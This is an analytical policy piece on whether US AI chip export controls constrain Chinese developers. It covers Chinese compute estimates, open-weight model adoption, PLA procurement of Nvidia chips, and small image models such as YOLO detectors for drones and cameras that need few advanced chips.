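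Chinese models' lag behind American ones has grown and shrunk since 2023 but has not disappeared. Every model at the top of Epoch's index in that period was American. US restrictions have not stopped Chinese companies from building good models, but these companies have yet to show that they can take the lead with less compute.

Chinese models' cost advantage has also become less certain. In April, CAISI found DeepSeek V4 cheaper than the most comparable American model on five of seven tests. In Artificial Analysis's December figures, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 at an average of $1.01 per task, while Zhipu's GLM-5.4 scored 42 at $5.08. Prices include profit margins and are only a rough guide to the compute used, but they should reflect any large and lasting Chinese lead in efficiency.

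### Chinese open-weight models abroad

Most leading Chinese developers release open-weight models, so a company with few chips can reach foreign users without running the models for them. A business in Ohio that downloads Alibaba's Qwen supplies its own computing power, usually from American chips, and controls on chip sales to China cannot prevent this. Bresnick (2026) argues in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that the American lead in chips and cloud services therefore helps Chinese models spread.

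Epoch AI found in 2026 that the best open-weight models lagged the best closed ones by only four months on average. The House Homeland Security Committee found that Chinese models were already widely used across the American economy and that no American open-weight model could compete with them at the same price and performance. It added that much of this use is hard to track, because a company can run a downloaded model without telling anyone.

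Each available measure of how widely Chinese models are used is incomplete. According to Wing, Chinese models went from almost none of OpenRouter's traffic to a majority within eighteen months. OpenRouter's customers are developers who like to compare models and prices, so its traffic is weak evidence of what large companies with direct contracts use. Jin and colleagues found that American and Chinese researchers use Chinese open models at similar rates. They found almost no mention of these models in American patents, perhaps because lawyers prefer to leave them out.

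Strong models are not always widely adopted. CAISI found that a month after its release, Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, had a tenth as many downloads as DeepSeek-R1 had at the same point, and less than a twentieth as many as OpenAI's open-weight model, gpt-oss.

It is unclear how much the controls caused this openness. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from a congressional commission on China, contrasts American spending on compute-heavy models with a Chinese strategy that export controls constrained only "to some extent". Jin and colleagues studied forks, the copies that developers make of open-source projects, around major US policy events. Weekly forks per project rose by 0.143 for Chinese language models and by 0.012 for American ones. The difference is in the expected direction, but the Chinese increase amounts to one extra copy per project every seven weeks. Beijing was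 also promoting open-source software before the controls, and open models are a cheap way for a newcomer to win users.

### What Chinese developers say about chips

Chinese developers have described chips as a serious constraint. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and that money had never been the obstacle. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen team, said that serving customers took up most of the team's compute, while OpenAI could devote huge amounts to research. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at less than 20%.

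DeepSeek's V3.2 paper says the model has narrower knowledge of the world than the leading closed models because it was trained with less compute. This is strong evidence, because a company gains little from admitting a weakness in a paper meant to promote its product.

The shortage has also delayed releases. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had postponed the successor to R1 after failing to train it on Huawei's Ascend chips, which Chinese officials had encouraged it to try. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept the Ascends for running the model. The delay therefore reflects problems with Huawei's chips and software as well as the shortage of chips.

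Chan told Congress that Chinese laboratories lack capital as well as chips. Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI, according to Caixin Global. Some of the gap between American and Chinese laboratories would probably remain even if Washington lifted every control. China has an advantage in electricity, which TIME suggests could become important if China's supply of chips grew.

### Estimates of Chinese compute

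The American lead in computing power is far larger than the lead in test scores. Huxiu cites an estimate by the Center for Technology & Statecraft that OpenAI and Anthropic will each control the equivalent of 1.8 million of Nvidia's B300 chips by the end of 2026. Each would have five times as much computing power as ByteDance's AI team and more than 36 times as much as DeepSeek, which implies about 360,000 B300s for ByteDance's team and fewer than 50,000 for DeepSeek.

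Even the smaller figure is a lot of compute by the standards of 2024. A B300 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 in 8-bit arithmetic, so 50,000 of them could in principle repeat V3's training run in about a day. DeepSeek has enough compute for many such runs, but it cannot support as many experiments, agents and users at the same time as its American competitors can.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that five American companies own over 70% of the world's AI compute, and that Google alone owns a quarter. Some of that compute goes to cloud customers and other products, so Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* (2026) estimates how much individual laboratories used at the end of 2025. These estimates are very uncertain, and the one for Google DeepMind ranges from about 1 million to 2.5 million H100 equivalents.

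China's supply of AI chips is even harder to estimate, because its companies get them from several sources. Some companies bought heavily before the US controls began. DeepSeek's parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had about 10,000 A100s by then. Chinese companies later bought H800s, H20s and some H200s legally, and Huawei supplied a limited number of its Ascend chips. A plausible estimate is that China will acquire the equivalent of 320,000 B300s in total in 2026, but the true figure could be from 150,000 to 600,000.

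Chinese companies also rent computing capacity abroad, which would not be included in a count of chips inside China. One cluster that ByteDance rents in South-East Asia may reach the equivalent of 250,000 B300 chips, nearly as much as the central estimate for all the computing power China acquires in a year.

Smuggled chips add an unknown amount of computing power. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in a report for the Washington think tank CNAS, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. That range is too wide for anyone to say with confidence how much computing power Chinese developers had in any given year.

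Forecasts have had the same problem. In October 2025 IFP, another Washington think tank, projected that the US would gain 31 times as much AI compute as China in 2026 if it banned all chip exports to China and nobody smuggled any. The US has since licensed H200 sales. CNAS also expected the compute gap to grow, and the late-2026 estimates for individual laboratories are consistent with a very large gap.

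Chinese models are difficult to use as evidence for or against the controls. If a good model was trained on stockpiled, rented or smuggled American chips, it may show that the controls had gaps or had not yet had time to work, but it does not show that Chinese developers can do without those chips. A weak model is also ambiguous evidence, because its developer may have lacked money or made poor decisions.

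From February 17, 2027, data centres abroad will need a US licence to keep providing large amounts of compute to Chinese companies, and American laboratories are making distillation harder. If Chinese companies lose some of their access to overseas compute and distillation, and their models still stay within several months of American ones, that would be better evidence for the critics than DeepSeek-V3 was.

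## Military and industrial AI that needs few advanced chips

Leading language models need thousands of advanced chips, but much of the AI in drones, cameras and factories does not. Some critics of the chip controls argue that armies mostly use AI that needs fewer of these chips, so a policy justified by military use restricts the wrong technology.

### How much less compute an image model needs

An AI model is less compute-heavy if a developer can train it within days on a few chips and run it on a chip too weak for the controls to cover. Object detectors, which find and label things in pictures, are an example. Developers can download the YOLO family of detectors for free and use them on drones, security cameras and production lines. YOLO26x, one of the larger models, has 62.7 million parameters and uses 313 billion operations to process each picture, according to *Optimizing YOLO27, YOLO26,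 YOLO11, and YOLOv8 for Fine-Grained Small-Object Detection and Segmentation* (2026).

A standard training recipe gives a rough estimate of its training compute. COCO, a public collection widely used for this purpose, has about 118,000 training pictures, and *Input Resolution Matters* (2026) used a smaller YOLO model trained on it for 100 passes. Training takes about three times as many operations per picture as running the model, so YOLO26x would need

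3 × 313 billion × 118,000 × 100 ≈ 1.1 × 10^19 FLOP.

| | YOLO26x | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-V3 ÷ YOLO26x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 62.7 million | 671 billion | 10,700 |
| Training compute | 1.1 × 10^19 FLOP | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 300,000 |
| Operations per picture or token | 313 billion | 74 billion | 0.24 |
| Memory for parameters, at 8 bits each | 63 megabytes | 671 gigabytes | 10,700 |

At the speed DeepSeek got from its H800s, one chip would train the detector in about nine hours. At a tenth of that speed, it would take four days. Training the detector for longer could make the gap in training compute several times smaller, but the gap would still be very large. It is larger for newer language models. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set its threshold at 10^26 operations, about 9 million times the detector's training compute.

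The detector can run on modest hardware mainly because it needs little memory. It does about four times as much arithmetic for one picture as DeepSeek-V3 does for one token, but its parameters fit in the memory of a small circuit board, while DeepSeek-V3's need at least nine H800 chips.

Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano is one such board. *LAF-YOLOv10 with Partial Convolution Backbone, Attention-Guided Feature Pyramid, Auxiliary P2 Head* (2026) tested a small object detector for drone images on it, and the detector processed 24 images a second using 11 watts. The board performs up to 40 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its total processing performance (TPP) is at most 320, a fifth of the lowest threshold in the US rules. Some detectors need even less computing power. In *Hardware Utilization and Inference Performance of Edge Object Detection Under Fault Injection* (2026), three detectors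 ran in real time on the much older Jetson Nano and used less than a quarter of its graphics processor.

Driver assistance is harder to classify because the controls could slow the training of a driving system without affecting the chip in the car. Nvidia's Drive Orin, which many Chinese carmakers have used, performs 254 trillion 8-bit operations per second, for a TPP of about 2,000. The chip rules do not cover it because they exempt chips with a TPP below 4,800 that are not meant for data centres. But carmakers train their driving software on huge amounts of video in data centres, where they compete with language model developers for the same chips.

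Even a weak chip can need a licence if the buyer is on the Entity List or the seller knows the chip is for the Chinese army. These rules are hard to enforce for boards that distributors sell in large numbers to factories, universities and hobbyists.

### Chinese robots, cameras and drones

The best figures are for industrial robots. China installed 354,000 of them in 2025, 20% more than in 2024 and 59% of the world total, according to International Federation of Robotics (IFR) figures reported in Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). Chinese factories had 2,027,000 robots by the end of 2024, twice as many as three years earlier, according to the IFR's *China Tops World Record of 2 Million Factory Robots* (2025).

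Chinese manufacturers supplied 195,000 of the robots installed in China in 2025, or 55%. Their sales grew by 15%, but foreign suppliers' sales grew by 27%, so the Chinese share fell from about 57% the year before. Chinese factories were therefore not simply replacing foreign robots with domestic ones. The president of the International Federation of Robotics (IFR) attributes China's success to a national robotics strategy that began ten years ago, well before the 2022 chip rules. The figures are a better measure of automation than of AI, since many industrial robots repeat a fixed programme and need no trained model.

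Chinese companies were already world leaders in surveillance before the controls on AI chips. In 2019, BIS put eight Chinese AI and surveillance companies on the Entity List. CSIS's *Understanding the Entities Listing in the Context of U.S.-China AI Competition*, written after the listing, calls one of them, Hikvision, the world's largest supplier of video surveillance equipment. Face recognition software from another Chinese company, Cloudwalk, has ranked near the top of the US government's accuracy tests, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition, digital ID firms land on DoD's list*.

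Data seem to have mattered a great deal to this success. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022) studied Chinese face recognition companies that won police contracts. Those whose contracts gave them access to a lot of surveillance video later developed significantly more commercial software than those with access to little. US chip controls cannot cut off companies' access to such video.

Patent counts are a misleading way to compare AI in China and the United States, because China grants far more patents of all kinds. China granted 183,302 AI patents in 2023, 3.8 times the 48,197 granted in the United States, according to *AI Patents in the United States and China* (2026). But it also granted 3.9 times as many patents overall, so AI made up about a fifth of patents in each country. The paper also found that computer vision was consistently among the three largest AI fields in both countries.

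China's strength in drones is also visible in what its army displays and seeks to buy. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* describes aerial and underwater drones and unmanned ground vehicles as prominent at the military parade of September 2025. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* reports that the army also seeks civilian models, with requests for drones from DJI, the world's largest maker of civilian drones, and for robot dogs from the Chinese company Unitree. Neither the parade nor the requests show how well the machines work or how much AI they contain.

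### What the Chinese army asks suppliers for

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) publishes many of its requests to suppliers. *China's Military AI Wish List*, a CSET study (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), analysed more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024. The PLA wanted software to help commanders make decisions, tools to combine data from many sensors, and systems to detect ships and submarines. It also asked for face recognition, fake video and cyber defence. Most budgets were small, and suppliers often had only three to six months to deliver, which suggests that the PLA was trying out many ideas cheaply.

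Guarding bases is one of the more ordinary uses. One request covered more than 1,000 cameras and 250 drones. *Artificial Intelligence and the People's Liberation Army* (2024), by the commercial data company Datenna, also found that military site security had been a recurring theme since 2020. Much of this work needs only the small image models described above.

Requests for large language models became more visible in 2025. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025), a study for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, found dozens of procurement documents over six months for tools based on DeepSeek's models. These were a small share of the notices on the procurement platform, which posts about 25,000 a day. Private companies won most of the contracts. One of the largest winners, 100 Trust, builds its computers mainly around Huawei's processors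 and Ascend AI chips.

### The chips named in tenders

WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) summarises the largest count of chips. The company, which sells data on Chinese businesses, examined more than 3,800 military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025. More than 540 of them named a particular AI chip.

| Nvidia chip | Records naming it | When US rules began to restrict sales to China generally |
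|---|---|---|
| A100 | 177 | 2022 |
| A800 | 70 | October 2023 |
| H100 | 58 | 2022 |
| H800 | 17 | October 2023 |

The A100 and A800 account for nearly half of the records that name a chip, but ordinary Chinese buyers could legally get both for part of the period. Requests for the H100 are better evidence that the army kept seeking restricted chips, because Nvidia needed a licence to sell it to China almost from the start. McFaul and Bresnick report that a military laboratory asked for sixteen H100s in May 2025 for research using Chinese language models. Another unit had asked in 2024 to rent time on Nvidia chips through a supplier.

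An army can do a lot with far fewer chips than the largest AI training projects use. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips even post Washington export controls* reports Nvidia's reply that advanced AI systems usually need at least 100,000 chips, far more than the tenders mention. That figure is fair for the largest projects. But Neowin's *China's military reportedly tried to acquire Nvidia chips for AI servers* reports three requests for at least eight H20s to run DeepSeek-R1, and eight have 768 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold the whole model. The largest contract WireScreen found, for a computing cluster at the National University of Defense Technology, was worth about $55 million. At $30,000 a chip, that would buy about 1,800 H100s, not far below the 2,048 H800s that DeepSeek used to train V3.

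Restricted chips may also reach China's defence sector through civilian institutions. *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026), by the Washington research group C4ADS, found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and mid-January 2026, for about $1.7 million. Some of these institutions have links to the defence industry, but the stated purposes included medicine and running a container terminal. One of the paper's examples was a tender that had not yet led to a contract.

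Tenders are an incomplete guide to what the army has, for several reasons:

- A request does not prove that anyone delivered the product or that the army uses it. Reuters, in a report carried by The Jerusalem Post, could not tell whether the Nvidia chips in military papers and patents had reached China before the controls.
- Secret projects do not appear. Probasco and colleagues found no requests for major weapons, and they left most requests about robots and autonomous vehicles for later papers.
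- Some buyers want AI chips for other work. One cyber unit in WireScreen's records wanted A100-class servers for cracking passwords.
- Outsiders cannot easily check the CSET findings, because the original documents are no longer online and the study does not cite them individually.

The tenders are therefore good evidence that parts of the army still wanted American chips, but they cannot show what share of Chinese military AI depends on those chips. Probasco and colleagues deliberately did not count requests by task or type of AI, because many were too vague or covered several tasks.

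### Whether chip limits miss military AI

Gupta and Reddie's *The LLM Mirage* (2026) makes the fullest case that the controls target the wrong technology. They argue that US policy treats the compute behind a model as a measure of its danger, but an army can instead build a small model for one task, using specialised data and hardware that anyone can buy. Controls on powerful chips would then block the most expensive way to develop military AI but not the cheaper ones.

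The paper's main example is Ukraine, whose forces run models with millions of parameters on Jetson Orin boards. It puts the boards at about a fourteenth of the computing power of Nvidia's H200, which is right for the strongest version but too high for the Orin Nano. It also cites a Chinese image dataset made to train a detector to recognise equipment on American and allied warships. These examples show that militarily useful AI can fall well below the thresholds, but not that most military AI does, since nobody has published a count.

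Gupta and Reddie also argue that Washington never defined which military uses of AI it wanted to prevent, so officials could loosen the limits without showing that the danger had fallen. They cite the decision to sell H200s to China, which the government debated largely in terms of business and competitiveness. They propose defining the danger by what a system can do and what its user intends, and testing for it regularly.

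This would describe the danger better, but it would be hard to turn into an export control. Customs officers can identify a chip but can't tell how the buyer intends to use it, and a licence requirement can't stop someone from downloading a small detection model. BIS also had reasons for the chip limits beyond drones and cameras, such as nuclear weapons. The argument is more convincing as a warning that the controls can do little against small models than as a reason to abandon the controls.

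Sam Bresnick of CSET writes in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (2026) that several military uses of AI, especially computer vision, "do not necessarily require advanced chips". He still defends the controls as a way to buy time, because combining data from many sensors and running large language models do need advanced computing.

### Large models in planning, intelligence and cyber operations

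The tenders support Bresnick's point about large models. In August 2025 a PLA unit wanted a DeepSeek-based system to translate, extract information and compare images. Another request concerned controlling groups of unmanned vehicles. A unit in Anhui province had earlier asked for a cyber training system that could work with DeepSeek and similar models. The CSET study of 9,000 requests probably understates this demand, because its data end in December 2024, a month before DeepSeek released R1.

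It is less clear how much the chip controls can limit these uses. The army can download DeepSeek's models for free and run one on a single server. It can also use Huawei's chips, as the contracts with 100 Trust suggest. The controls therefore have more effect on how many large models the army can run at once and how good the next Chinese models are. The effect on model quality could be important in cyber operations, where Kimi K3 scored less than half as well as leading American models.

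Chinese military writers disagree about how useful these models are. Cheung and Lau report enthusiasm at aircraft design institutes and at the National University of Defense Technology, along with worries about delays, unstable answers and small tests. Some of the technical claims look unreliable. For example, experts at an army academy reportedly consider R1 too large for small autonomous vehicles and V3 more suitable because it is more compact, but the two models have the same number of parameters.

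### Small models made from large ones

Supporters can also answer that good small models increasingly depend on large ones. A developer can distil a small model from a large one, or have a large model label pictures that people would otherwise label by hand. The laboratory that asked for sixteen H100s wanted to use "DeepSeek-70B", probably a version of an American model, Meta's Llama, that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers. Smaller models are also easy to adapt once a developer publishes them. USCC counted more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen on one popular website.

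If better large models lead to better small ones, a limit on frontier compute could slow AI that runs on weak chips. The effect is likely to be larger for language than for object detection, because developers can train a good detector directly on human-labelled pictures. It would also come slowly, since developers can still use the large models already published to train small ones. A Chinese drone maker could use an American or Chinese open-weight model to label its pictures without owning any restricted chips.

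### Evidence on the effect of the controls

No published study isolates the effect of the chip controls on Chinese drones, surveillance, robots or driver assistance. The closest studies measure other things. Jin and colleagues tracked copies of language model software. *Hardware Restrictions and AI Competition*, a 2026 conference paper, found that scores on AI tests rose after successive restrictions on Nvidia's chips, but scores were rising almost everywhere in those years, so the timing is weak evidence that the restrictions caused the increase.

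Zhang, Lee and Lou (2025), in *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China*, found that companies traded on Chinese exchanges applied for more patents and put more into research after BIS added them to the Entity List. Their data cover 2017 to 2022 and combine companies from many fields. Hayakawa and Yang found no significant change in research spending at a similar group of companies, so even the general effect of listing is uncertain.

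Without such a study, China's progress in these fields cannot count as a side effect of the controls. China's robotics strategy and large surveillance companies predate the controls, and most of the small chips involved were never subject to the thresholds. For the same reasons, this progress is weak evidence that the controls have failed to limit the technology they do cover. It does support the narrower criticism that officials cannot expect limits on data-centre chips to keep image recognition out of Chinese drones and cameras.

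The 2019 listings of surveillance companies might allow a more direct test. They restricted the companies' purchases of American technology, including technology well below the later thresholds for AI chips. Researchers could therefore compare the accuracy and sales of the listed companies' products with those of similar unlisted companies. They would also have to account for access to police data, since a company with more video might have improved faster regardless of which chips it could buy.
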